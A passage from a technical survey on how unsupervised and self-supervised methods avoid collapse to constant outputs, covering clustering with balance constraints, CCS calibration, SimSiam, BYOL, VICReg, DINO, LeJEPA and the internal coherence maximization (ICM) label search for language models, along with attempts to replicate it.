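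Hu and colleagues found in early tests that such a penalty could leave the class sizes far from the reference, so they used a constraint instead, with a tolerance of 1% of the reference's entropy. For a 99/1 reference, the tolerance would be about 0.0006, tight enough to exclude the constant labeling. However, their published experiments used only the equal reference. One dataset, Reuters news stories in four classes, has 43% of its items in the largest class, so four exactly equal clusters could reach at most 82% accuracy. IMSAT averaged 71.0% on this dataset, compared with 54.1% for k-means.

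When the class sizes are unknown, designers loosen the transport problem. *PROTOCOL* (2025), which clusters items described by several kinds of data, lists three such methods. One assigns labels in proportion to class sizes, another sets upper and lower limits on the sizes, and the third uses *partial transport*, which assigns only some of the items, so that doubtful ones can go unlabeled for a time. Another 2025 paper, *Deep Cut-informed Graph Embedding and Clustering*, requires the labels to match the clusters' mixing proportions, their estimated shares of the data. If a program estimated these shares from its own labels, the estimates, and the constraint with them, could drift toward a single cluster.

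*Beyond Looking Up, Try Looking Around* (2026) tests CAOT, a variant of optimal transport, on short texts such as tweets and news headlines. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of CAOT, conventional transport, and k-means on the representations before training.

| Dataset | K-means, untrained | Conventional transport | CAOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 53.8 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| GoogleNews, titles and snippets | 65.5 | 62.0 | 83.5 |
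| GoogleNews, snippets | 59.5 | 61.5 | 79.6 |
| GoogleNews, titles | 59.8 | 58.4 | 73.5 |
| SearchSnippets | 54.5 | 73.9 | 80.1 |
| AgNews | 64.4 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| StackOverflow | 60.5 | 85.8 | 86.0 |
| Biomedical | 38.3 | 47.0 | 47.4 |

The gains are concentrated in the datasets with unequal classes. They range from 6 to 35 points in the first five rows and are less than half a point in the last three. On Tweet and two of the GoogleNews sets, the clusters were worse after training with conventional transport than the k-means clusters from before training. The paper attributes the improvement mainly to CAOT rather than to the other parts of its training.

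### Shifting the threshold for a language model's answers

A language model that answers yes-no questions can lean toward one answer much as a clustering network leans toward one cluster. Calibration, the step that improved the models' own answers in the earlier comparison with CCS, has the same form as equipartition. If l⁺ and l⁻ are the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", Burns and colleagues answer "Yes" when

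l⁺ > l⁻ + γ

and choose γ so that half of the questions get each answer. With two clusters, strict equipartition ranks the items by their odds and cuts the list in the middle, which is the same operation.

The average rose from 62.8% to 67.2% on datasets with balanced answers, which favour the method most. All six language models improved, by between 2.6 points (T0) and 7.7 points (DeBERTa).

The shift can introduce errors when the questions are unbalanced. A model that ranks the ten questions perfectly, with every "Yes" question above every "No" question, would answer "Yes" to only five of them after the shift and get one wrong. If such a model judged whether 100 proposed plans were catastrophic, and one was, the shift would make it label 50 of them catastrophic. The method also needs a batch of questions, and the answer to one question can change when the others in the batch do.

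### Grounds for assuming balance

The best evidence that a dataset's classes are balanced is how the dataset was built. If two replies to a request appear in random order, the first is better about half the time, whatever the replies say. With 1,000 pairs and no ties, the share of pairs in which the first reply is better has a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points around 50%.

Random wording can balance yes-no questions in the same way, but the answers may then depend only on the wording. Suppose a designer tosses a coin for each plan and asks either "Is this plan safe?" or "Is this plan catastrophic?" About half of the right answers are then "Yes". But if 99% of the plans are safe, a program that always answers "Yes" to the first question and "No" to the second gives answers that are balanced, confident and 99% correct, even though they don't distinguish one plan from another.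 The designer can catch this without labels by checking whether the answers vary within each wording.

Class sizes can also come from records outside the dataset, such as a hospital's figures on how common a disease is among its patients. These figures seldom justify assuming a 50/50 split, but they can serve as the reference distribution. A skewed reference gives weaker protection against collapse.

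The distribution of the scores gives weaker evidence. If the scores form two humps and the even split falls between them, the split at least doesn't cut through a group. If the split passes through the middle of a hump, the balance assumption is probably dividing items that belong together. But the humps may reflect a property unrelated to the classes the designer wants.

If the class sizes are still uncertain, the designer can rerun the labeling with several assumed sizes, such as 50/50, 75/25 and 90/10, and see which labels change. In the four-item example, switching from 50/50 to 75/25 moves item 3 back to cluster A and changes no other label. Equal classes in a program's output are not evidence that the true classes are balanced if the program was required to make them equal.

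## Keeping learned representations from becoming constant

A clustering program puts each photograph into one of a limited number of classes. Many image networks produce a richer output, a *representation* of perhaps 2,048 numbers, which users can feed into a small classifier for their own task. Nobody knows the right numbers in advance, so the training objective only compares the numbers for some images with those for others. Giving every photograph the same numbers is a trivial solution to this objective. Researchers have found several remedies and measured what happens when each is removed, which is useful to designers of other objectives.

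### Two views of one photograph

In *joint-embedding learning*, a program makes two altered copies, or *views*, of a photograph by cropping it at random and changing its colours. A network turns each view into a vector (a list of numbers), and training makes the two vectors more alike. A cropped and tinted photograph of a truck still shows a truck, so the network should learn to ignore such changes and respond to the rest of the picture. But suppose the objective is only the average of

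|z − z′|²

where z and z′ are the vectors for the two views. A network that gives every photograph the same vector reaches zero, the lowest possible value.

This is *complete collapse*. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, distinguish it from *dimensional collapse*, in which the vectors differ but fill only some of the available directions. Here are both, for four photographs and vectors of two numbers:

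| | Vectors for the four photographs | Standard deviation of each number | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete collapse | (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0, 0 |
| Dimensional collapse | (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) | 1 and 1 | 2, 0 |
| No collapse | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 1 and 1 | 1, 1 |

The *spectrum* is the set of singular values of the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vectors vary together. Each singular value is the variance of the vectors along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Complete collapse is easy to see because the standard deviation of every number falls to zero. Dimensional collapse can leave the standard deviations unchanged, for example when the second number in each vector is a copy of the first. In that case, the collapse shows up only in the spectrum, as values at or near zero.

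If vectors of d numbers have length 1 and are spread evenly over all directions, each number has a standard deviation across the vectors of about 1/√d, or 0.022 for d = 2,048. This value is a benchmark for a training run whose representations have not become constant.

Whether one finds collapse can depend on which layer one measures. Most methods compute the loss on the output of a few extra layers, called the *projector*, which users discard after training. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) shows dimensional collapse after the projector but not before it. Jing and colleagues found that without a projector, the representation itself collapses in some directions.

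### Pushing different photographs apart

*Contrastive* methods such as SimCLR add *negative examples*, which are other photographs in the same batch. In the version that Jing and colleagues analyse, the loss for a photograph is

−log [ e^(−|z − z′|²/2) / ( e^(−|z − z′|²/2) + Σ e^(−|z − zⱼ|²/2) ) ]

where the sum runs over the vectors zⱼ of the other photographs. The loss is small when z is close to z′ and far from every zⱼ. If all the vectors are the same, every exponential equals 1, and the loss is log N for a batch of N photographs, about 5.5 for N = 256. A constant output therefore does no better than guessing which of 256 vectors belongs to the other view.

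SimCLR works best with large batches. It normally uses 4,096 images at a time, and its accuracy drops by about four points with 256, according to *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021).

One might expect the pushing to fill every direction, but it doesn't. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet and found that a number of the 128 singular values had dropped to zero. They trace this to two causes, which they prove for linear networks:

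- Where the alterations vary the data more than the photographs themselves differ, training shrinks the network's weights to zero. If the program changes colours violently enough, the network stops responding to colour.
- In a network with several layers, each direction grows at a rate proportional to its current strength, so directions that start weak fall far behind.

The loss of colour follows more or less directly from the objective, which rewards ignoring whatever the alterations change. The slow growth of weak directions is a side effect of training, unrelated to what the designer wanted.

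### Treating one vector as fixed

*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, a method that surprised many researchers by working without negative examples. One network sees one view of an image and predicts the vector that a second network gives to another view. The second network's weights are a slowly moving average of the first's. BYOL reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet's thousand classes in the usual test, which freezes the network and trains a linear classifier on its representations.

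Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the moving average as well. Their method, SimSiam, passes both views through the same network and then passes one vector through a small extra network, the *predictor* h. The loss for a pair is

−cos( h(z), stopgrad(z′) )

The *stop-gradient* operation treats z′ as a constant. Training adjusts the network so that h(z) moves toward z′, but ignores the fact that the same adjustment also moves z′. (The method then repeats the step with the views exchanged.) The lowest possible loss is −1, and a constant output reaches it. This is what happened when Chen and He took the parts away:

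| SimSiam, 100 passes through the data | Accuracy | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 67.7% | No |
| Without stop-gradient | 0.1% | Yes |
| Without predictor | 0.1% | Yes |
| With a predictor fixed at its random starting weights | 1.5% | No, the loss stays high |
| Without batch normalization in the extra layers | 34.6% | No |

In Chen and He's SimSiam experiments on ImageNet, removing stop-gradient made the loss fall quickly to its minimum of −1 and the standard deviation of the normalized outputs fall to zero. The resulting network was useless, with an accuracy of 0.1%, the same as guessing. With stop-gradient, the standard deviation stayed near 1/√d, where d is the output dimension. Chen and He point out that low accuracy doesn't prove collapse, because a run whose loss diverges can also end at 0.1%, so one also has to check the loss and the standard deviation.

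### Why the constant solution doesn't win

A constant output is still an optimum of SimSiam's objective, so something about the training must keep the network from reaching it. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) developed a theory of how training does this in linear networks in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*.

Suppose each photograph is a number drawn from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each view adds independent noise with variance σ². The encoder multiplies its input by w, so its output collapses to a constant when w = 0. The predictor multiplies the encoder's output by p. The loss is half the average of (pwx₁ − wx₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are the two views.

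Without stop-gradient, training changes w at the rate

−w[(1 − p)² + σ²(1 + p²)]

The bracket is positive, so w always shrinks toward zero. The network can reduce its error by making both outputs smaller, and it does. With stop-gradient the rate becomes

pw[1 − (1 + σ²)p]

Now w grows as long as p is positive and below 1/(1 + σ²), because the target stays fixed and shrinking w no longer reduces the loss. The formula also explains why SimSiam collapses without a predictor. Setting p = 1 gives −σ²w, so w shrinks again.

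The most accurate predictor is p = 1/(1 + σ²), and w stops growing at that value, so the predictor has to be good but not perfect. Tian and colleagues tested this by replacing BYOL's predictor with the best linear one at every training step on STL-10, a set of small photographs. Classification accuracy was about 41%, compared with 74% to 75% when the predictor learned gradually.

*Weight decay*, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, changes the picture. In the theory it ties w to p, so that both survive or both vanish, and p then changes at the rate p²[1 − (1 + σ²)p] − ηp, where η is the strength of the decay. Take σ² = 0.25:

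- With η = 0.15, a run that starts with p above 0.2 climbs to 0.6, and one that starts below 0.2 falls to zero.
- With η = 0.25, every run falls to zero.

Whether training collapses therefore depends on the starting weights and the settings. Vectors with many dimensions have a separate p for each direction, so some directions can fall to zero while others stay nonzero, which is called dimensional collapse. However, removing weight decay lowered BYOL's accuracy on STL-10 from 74.5% to 70.6%, so it is not a solution.

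Tian and colleagues used the theory to compute a predictor from the spectrum of its inputs, without training it. This predictor reached 72.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor.

But it makes the strong assumptions that the networks are linear, the data and the noise vary equally in all directions, and the predictor is symmetric. Tian and colleagues find that many of their conclusions hold in realistic networks, but they don't formally analyze the two-layer predictor that people use in practice. Chen and He had proposed that SimSiam alternates between two problems much as k-means does, and they conceded that this doesn't explain why it avoids collapse. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) argues that a part of the gradient prevents collapse by working against the component all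 the vectors share. These accounts may be compatible, but none guarantees that a particular run with a real network won't collapse.

### Putting the spread into the objective

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, took the more direct route of penalizing collapse. Their loss has three parts, with Z and Z′ standing for a batch of vectors from each view:

λ·s(Z, Z′) + μ[v(Z) + v(Z′)] + ν[c(Z) + c(Z′)]

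- The invariance term s is the average squared distance between the two vectors of a pair.
- The variance term is v = (1/d) Σ max(0, 1 − Sⱼ), where Sⱼ = √(Var(zⱼ) + ε) is the standard deviation of the jth number over the batch, with a tiny ε for stability. It is zero once every standard deviation reaches 1.
- The covariance term is c = (1/d) Σ Cᵢⱼ², summed over all pairs of different numbers, where Cᵢⱼ is their covariance.

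In the table of four photographs, complete collapse has v ≈ 1 and c = 0, while dimensional collapse has v = 0 and c = 1, so each term penalizes a failure that the other doesn't. With the published settings (λ = μ = 25, ν = 1, ε = 0.0001), a constant output has a loss of 49.5. The loss is zero for a network whose vectors agree, vary enough and have dimensions that don't duplicate one another.

Bardes and colleagues use the standard deviation rather than the variance in v because the gradient of the variance vanishes as outputs collapse. Suppose two outputs each lie at distance δ from their mean, on opposite sides. Their standard deviation is δ, which rises at a constant rate as they separate. Their variance is δ², whose slope, 2δ, approaches zero as δ does. A penalty on low variance would therefore be large for a nearly collapsed network but would barely push its outputs apart.

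Barlow Twins uses correlations. If Cᵢⱼ is now the correlation, over the batch, between the ith number for one view and the jth number for the other, the loss is

Σ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ Cᵢⱼ²

where the second sum covers i ≠ j. A number that never varies can't be correlated with anything, so the first sum excludes constant outputs as well as rewarding agreement. The second sum penalizes duplicates.

| Terms in the loss | Barlow Twins | VICReg |
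|---|---|---|
| Agreement between views only | – | Collapse |
| Agreement and variation | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| Agreement, variation and no duplicates | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| No duplicates only | 0.1% | – |

The two columns come from training runs of different lengths (300 and 100 passes through the data), so they are only roughly comparable. Still, in both methods, preventing complete collapse gets the network to only about 57%, and also preventing duplicates adds 11 to 14 points.

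Bardes and colleagues also added their variance term to methods that rely on stop-gradient. SimSiam without a predictor or batch normalization collapsed on its own but reached 56.8% accuracy with the variance term. SimSiam with a predictor but without batch normalization rose from 35.1% to 67.3%, and unmodified BYOL rose from 69.3% to 70.2%. Bardes and colleagues suggest that such methods collapse very slowly and that the variance term stops this. BYOL's gain of about one point is weak evidence for that, but the large gains in the weakened versions of SimSiam show that an explicit term can substitute for several architectural tricks.

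### Two remedies that need each other

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduces DINO, in which a *student* network learns to match a *teacher* whose weights are a moving average of the student's. Both networks score each view on K categories and convert the scores to probabilities. They can collapse by putting every photograph in the same category, like the constant labeling of the ten questions, or by giving every photograph equal probability in all K categories, like the one-half labeling.

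The remedies change only the teacher's output. *Centering* subtracts a running average of the teacher's scores, which keeps any one category from scoring highest for every photograph. *Sharpening* divides the scores by a small number, the *temperature*, which increases the differences between them. Suppose there are two categories, A and B, and the teacher gives one photograph scores of 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, and another 0.20 for A and 0.10 for B. The table gives the resulting probability of A, using a temperature of 0.04 for sharpening and 1 otherwise.

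| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Sharpening only | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Centering only | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.22 |

Sharpening alone pushes both photographs into A, and centering alone leaves both near one half. Together they separate the photographs.

Caron and colleagues checked the effects of centering and sharpening during training by splitting the loss into the entropy of the teacher's output and the divergence between teacher and student. When they omitted either operation, the divergence fell to zero, which means that the output had become constant. The entropy went to 0 without centering and to its maximum, log K, without sharpening, so its value identifies which kind of collapse has occurred. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) reports a simpler warning sign, a rapid growth in the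 average output vector as accuracy fell in experiments without centering.

DINO also needs a teacher that changes more slowly than the student to avoid collapse. Accuracy was 0.1% when the teacher was a copy of the current student, 66.6% when it was the student from the previous epoch, and 72.8% when it was a moving average of the student. Replacing centering with equipartition made little difference (72.2%). Uniform output is still a fixed point of DINO's training, because the loss gives no gradient when the student and teacher outputs are both uniform.

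### Gaussian targets and world models

Recent work has moved toward explicit regularization terms. *LeJEPA* (2025) is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of method that predicts the vector of one part of the data from the vector of another. It pushes the vectors toward an *isotropic Gaussian*, a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in all directions. This distribution has a flat spectrum, which rules out both complete and dimensional collapse. As *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) explains, LeJEPA's regularizer, SIGReg, projects the vectors onto random lines and checks whether each projection is Gaussian, relying on a theorem that a distribution is determined by all its one-dimensional projections. The LeJEPA paper argues that the isotropic Gaussian minimizes the worst-case error on later tasks. It claims to eliminate collapse "by design" and reports tests on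 over 60 architectures.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) applied SIGReg to *world models*, which predict how a scene will change so that a program can plan its actions. A world model that predicts vectors is especially prone to a trivial solution, because the future is easy to predict if every scene has the same vector. Earlier models avoided this by using a frozen pretrained network or by adding VICReg's terms, whose several weights are sensitive and need tuning, according to *Sub-JEPA* (2026). LeWorldModel uses only a prediction loss and SIGReg. It has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours.

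*VJEPA* (2026) proves that no optimum of its objective maps every context to the same vector. The theorem assumes that the target vectors already differ, so it doesn't apply if the target network collapses too.

An explicit term can also miss its target. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) find that SIGReg doesn't produce isotropic features and that it conflicts with the term rewarding agreement between views. Their looser version controls the lengths and directions of the vectors separately, and it matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Their criticism concerns the shape of the feature distribution, and a constant output still scores badly under SIGReg.

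A more serious problem is that vectors spread evenly in all directions may still hold the wrong information. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) trains world models on a simulated task of moving cubes, with ordinary and with randomized backgrounds, and concludes that SIGReg alone doesn't ensure that the vectors distinguish different states of the same environment. It calls this failure *static collapse*. An encoder could produce it by using differences between backgrounds to spread out the vectors, while giving nearly the same vector to every position of the cube against any one background. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) describes a similar selective loss of information about what causes what. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) proposes also requiring the vectors to contain enough information to recover the agent's actions.

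### From vectors to labels

Negative examples, VICReg, Barlow Twins and SIGReg change the objective so that a constant output scores badly. SimSiam, BYOL and DINO leave a constant output as a possible endpoint of training and rely on the training dynamics to avoid it. Changing the objective is the safer approach for someone designing a score for labelings. Many label-free methods try several runs and keep the one with the best score, as Burns and colleagues did with CCS. If the constant solution is still an optimum, this procedure selects a collapsed run whenever there is one, and a more thorough search is more likely to find one. A program that searches over labelings directly may also have no gradients, in which case it can't use the stop-gradient that SimSiam, BYOL and DINO rely on.

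VICReg's variance term can be applied to yes/no answers almost unchanged. If a share s of the answers is "Yes", their standard deviation is √(s(1 − s)), which is 0 for a constant labeling, 0.5 for an even split and about 0.10 for a 99-to-1 split. A penalty that applies only below 0.09 excludes both the constant labeling and the answer of one half to every question, and unlike equipartition, it doesn't prefer 50/50 to 99/1. The designer still has to guess how rare the rarer answer might be and measure the spread over enough questions. If one answer in a hundred is rare on average, about 37% of batches of 100 contain no rare answer, and the term would penalize the correct labels in those batches.

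The designer must also choose which items to measure the spread over. In the earlier example, answering "Yes" to every question labels ten of the twenty statements "true" and ten "false", which gives the largest possible standard deviation. Measured over the ten answers, however, the spread is zero. This is a small example of static collapse, with the last word of the statement in place of the background. The remedy is to require variation among the items that the labels are supposed to tell apart.

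## Labels that predict one another: collapse in language-model label search

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches over labelings directly, without gradients. A labeling that gives every example the same label is very easy for a language model to predict, and whether ICM avoids it depends on the details of its score and search procedure.

### The score

Wen and colleagues turn each task into claims that are true or false. In the GSM8K mathematics task, for example, the model reads a problem, a proposed solution and the words "I think this Claim is", and the label is the next word. If D is the set of labeled items, the score is

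U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

- The *mutual predictability* P(D) is Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, the rest of D). The model reads every other item with its label, then item xᵢ, and p is the probability it gives to that item's label yᵢ.
- The *inconsistency count* I(D) is ΣΣ c(i, j), where c is 1 if the labels of items i and j contradict each other and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over both orders, so it counts each contradictory pair twice.
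- The weight α starts at 50. Wen and colleagues sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 if the search is rejecting too many labels.

P(D) sums over the labels without dividing by their number, which matters a great deal for collapse. Suppose a dataset has 50 pairs of replies, and each pair produces two claims, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". One labeling marks the 100 claims sensibly, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.85. Another marks every claim true, and the model gives each label 0.98 because the other 99 labels in its context are also "true".

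| | Sensible labeling | "True" everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities, in nats | −16.3 | −2.0 |
| The same, times 50 | −813 | −101 |
| Inconsistency count | 0 | 100 |
| Score with a sum | −813 | −201 |
| Score if P(D) were an average | −8 | −101 |

With a sum, the constant labeling scores highest by a wide margin, even though it contradicts itself on every pair. The penalty would reverse the ranking only if α were below about 7. With an average, the penalty would easily reverse it. So the score as printed doesn't exclude the constant labeling in this example, and the search procedure has to.

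### The search and the repair

The search uses *simulated annealing*, a method that sometimes accepts a worse solution so that it doesn't get stuck early. It starts by giving random labels to eight items and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose an item. An unlabeled item that shares a constraint with a labeled one is about 100 times more likely to be chosen than other items.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable after reading the other labeled items.
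3. Repair any contradictions that the new label causes.
4. Keep the change if the score rises by Δ > 0. Otherwise keep it with probability e^(Δ/T).

The temperature T is 10 at the first step, 1.8 at the hundredth and 1.3 at the thousandth, so the search becomes more selective.

Every log-probability is negative, so adding a label lowers the sum unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. At the hundredth step, the search has a 57% chance of accepting a label with a probability of 0.98 and a 1% chance of accepting one with a probability of 0.85, if neither changes the probabilities of the other labels. The search therefore favours the labels that are easiest to predict, and when nearly every example already has the same label, the easiest to predict is another copy of it.

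The repair step is the main protection against collapse, but Wen and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their prose, the program always replaces a contradictory pair of labels with the best consistent pair. In their pseudocode, it does so only if the total score rises.

The difference between the pseudocode and the prose description matters once a labeling has become constant. Changing one of the hundred "true" labels to "false" would give that label a probability of about 0.02, which lowers the score by about 195 and removes a penalty of only 2. Under the pseudocode, the repair would reject the change, so it could prevent a collapse only by acting while the labels are still mixed. Under the prose description, it would make the change anyway.

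The model can't read thousands of long examples at once, so long inputs need a different version of the method. Wen and colleagues divide the data into parts, fine-tune a model on all but one, and use it to relabel the remaining part. In each group of linked items, the program keeps the label the model is most confident in and changes the others to fit. The program always makes this repair, so the labels can't all be the same if the data include both orders of every comparison.

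Neither kind of repair helps on GSM8K against the labeling that marks every solution wrong, since that labeling contradicts nothing.

### Accuracy and ablations

The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama 3 models after learning from four kinds of labels. The correct training labels for Alpaca came from crowd workers, unlike those for the other datasets. The ± figures come from three runs.

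| Task | Correct or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 ± 0.5 | 77.0 ± 0.8 | 75.1 ± 0.7 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 ± 1.0 | 90.9 ± 0.6 | 81.9 ± 1.6 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 ± 0.6 | 68.0 ± 0.7 | 65.2 ± 0.5 | 53.0 |
| Sex of a blog post's author | 80.5 ± 0.3 | 79.7 ± 0.4 | 77.0 ± 0.0 | – |

According to Wen and colleagues, the Llama base models were about 48% accurate on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca before ICM was applied, so its gains are large. However, three runs give little evidence of how often the method collapses. If one run in five collapsed, there would still be a 51% chance of seeing no collapse in three runs.

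Without the constraints, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell moderately and the labels rarely all became the same, but on Alpaca the labels almost always did. Wen and colleagues report that the best runs are often as good without the constraints, though results vary more. They regard mutual predictability as the more important term.

The paper doesn't explain why the two datasets differ. One plausible reason is that a language model tends not to label an obvious falsehood "true", even when the prompt contains 99 other claims with that label. TruthfulQA contains many claims for which a 70-billion-parameter model strongly favors one label. Comparisons between two chatbot replies are often close, so the other labels in the prompt have more influence.

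They also tried to make the search fail by starting it from wrong labels. On TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter model, starting from eight wrong labels reduced accuracy moderately, and the search later corrected many of the early mistakes. If the score had treated a labeling and its flip alike, a search that began this way should have tended to end with every label reversed. The model's understanding of the word "true" evidently steered the search back toward correct labels. This result covers one model on one dataset and doesn't show what happens on Alpaca, where that effect seems to be weaker.

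Starting with more labels did more harm. When the search began with every item labeled, either at random or by the model's unaided guesses, it often got stuck in a poor solution. With no initial labels, the search did little better than guessing.

The poem task exposed a failure other than collapse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, which were filtered so that only one in each pair mentioned the sun, and that poem always counted as the better one. Nothing in the task description hinted at this rule. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model could presumably still find labels that predicted one another under its own idea of a good poem, so a user who saw a high score would have had no sign of the failure.

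### Attempts to reproduce ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official ICM program on two of the datasets. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program finished labeling 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. They confirmed with Wen and colleagues that their settings matched the published experiments, and other researchers told them of similar problems.

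A score of 46% on 256 two-way choices is about what guessing gives. The score doesn't show which failure occurred, because labels that are all the same and labels that track an irrelevant property can both produce it. A user also couldn't have stopped the run at its peak accuracy, because finding the peak requires the correct answers. For this reason, Shrivastava and colleagues consider it unfair to report the peak accuracy.

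They also tested simpler methods on the same data, and most of these methods leave out the search for mutually predictable labels. In *bootstrapping*, a model labels some items, then labels them again using those labels as examples. On TruthfulQA, each round brought the results closer to those from correct examples. On GSM8K, the results took at least two rounds to improve much. On Alpaca, using a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of using correct examples. Fine-tuning on the model's first guesses, after making them consistent, almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA.

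With more than ten times as many training examples, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 points, but most of the simple methods gained nothing. Some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

The collapsing runs generated new labels between training steps, so the training targets changed along with the model. Generating the labels once and keeping them fixed prevented the collapse, much as DINO's slowly changing teacher did for image networks. But the fixed labels brought no gain from the extra data either. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM on the large sets, partly because of the compute it requires. The model must predict every label again at each step, so the work grows with the square of the number of items. Labeling 256 items took hours on four Nvidia H200 processors, whereas bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

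One weakness of the reproduction as evidence is that the official program put a stray space at the end of each prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues found that this lowers accuracy, because the model expects a number after the space. The space might explain part of the gap between their figures and others, but a method that fails because of one space is also hard to rely on without labels. The unaided model also scored about ten points higher on the blog posts in their tests than in the original tests, and they could not determine why.

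*Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, an informal replication by the programmer mychiffonn, omitted the repair step and scored between 56% and 60% on 100 TruthfulQA examples over four runs, no better than an unaided Llama model. It also used different models from the original study, so the missing repair step is only one possible cause of the low scores.

Other researchers have had more success. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to infer the opinions of particular groups, such as a country's citizens or a party's supporters. Feng also worked on the original ICM paper. A chat model given ICM's labels as examples predicted the majority view in national surveys 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when given the correct labels. On a survey of American political opinion, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%.

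The method failed for some groups and models. It did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and it made them worse for Brazil. With OLMo-3-7B, a small model, the ICM examples lowered performance on three of the four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues ran the search from several starting points and kept the labeling with the highest score. This is risky because it would select the constant labeling if that scored highest.

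*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applied ICM to moral judgments with four models. Accuracy was at least 81% with every model on a collection of everyday judgments. Judgments about which of two experiences is more pleasant were harder, and two of the smaller models reached only 60%.

Another of their tests can't detect collapse. It pairs human rights with 213 identities in claims such as "women have the right to equal pay" and measures how consistently a model affirms them. ICM failed on 4.1% of the claims, compared with 12.0% for the base models and 9.9% for the chat models. But a model that labeled every claim "true" would never fail, so a low rate may reflect sound judgment or a drift toward one label.

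### Does mutual predictability matter?

Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with sets of labels that were equally accurate but had errors in random places. Models given ICM's labels as examples did substantially better. Mahbub and colleagues found the same, with a gap of about eight points on the two opinion surveys. On the national surveys, the equally accurate but less coherent labels were no more useful than having no examples.

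This result shows that the pattern of errors matters. A model's own mistakes follow its idea of the task, so it can learn a single rule from them, while random errors obscure any rule. The result doesn't show that the search is needed. Shrivastava and colleagues note that bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability without computing it, because the model chooses each new label after reading its earlier ones.

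The same group tested the idea on probes, with a method that searches for consistent labels from which a probe can predict held-out labels. It did about as well as CCS. They suggest that for a probe, mutual predictability amounts to placing the boundary far from the data, much as the confidence term in CCS does. In comments on the announcement by Wen and colleagues, the mentor of these follow-up experiments became more sceptical that mutual predictability is essential. Another commenter, who was replicating ICM, thought that consistency and prompt words that name the task, such as "truthfulness", mattered much more.

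### One measure of coherence for several methods

Qiu and colleagues place ICM in a wider family of methods. They define coherence as the log-probability of a whole set of answers, with the model predicting each answer from the ones before it, whereas ICM has the model predict each answer from all the others. In *debate*, two copies of a model argue opposite sides and revise their arguments in turn. Qiu and colleagues show that this is a way to maximize coherence over two items. Simple bootstrapping approximates the same process when the model samples at its ordinary temperature.

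Their version is more principled than ICM's because it is a probability, whereas ICM's sum uses each label several times as evidence for the others. But it still favours constant labelings, which is easy to check with a crude predictor that ignores the items and uses Laplace's rule of succession. After reading n labels, of which t are "true", this predictor gives the next label a probability of (t + 1)/(n + 2) of being "true". The table shows its scores for 100 labels, in nats.

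| Labeling | Each label predicted from earlier ones | Each label predicted from all others |
|---|---|---|
| 100 "true" | −4.6 | −1.0 |
| 50 "true" and 50 "false" | −71.4 | −70.3 |

The constant labeling scores slightly lower when each label is predicted only from earlier ones, because the first few labels are still uncertain. To match it, a mixed labeling would need a geometric mean probability of about 95.5% per label under this measure and about 99% under the other. A language model also reads the items, so it can reach these probabilities when it is confident, but on difficult questions neither measure offers much protection against the constant labeling.

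Qiu and colleagues prove a more limited result in favor of coherence. Suppose a learner has some correct answers and uses coherence to choose among labelings that fit them. Measuring coherence with the model closest to the process that generated the answers then gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. They caution that the model with the best guarantee may not give the best results in practice, and they did not compare coherence with other ways of choosing among labelings.

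ICM and bootstrapping have no correct answers to fit, and Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the model's earlier training takes the place of those answers. If so, the number of unlabeled items should be about the same as the number of relevant examples in the earlier training. With too many items from a narrow area, coherence can outweigh what the model has learned, and the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large. This is consistent with the collapse that Shrivastava and colleagues saw on large training sets, although nobody has tested whether it is the cause.

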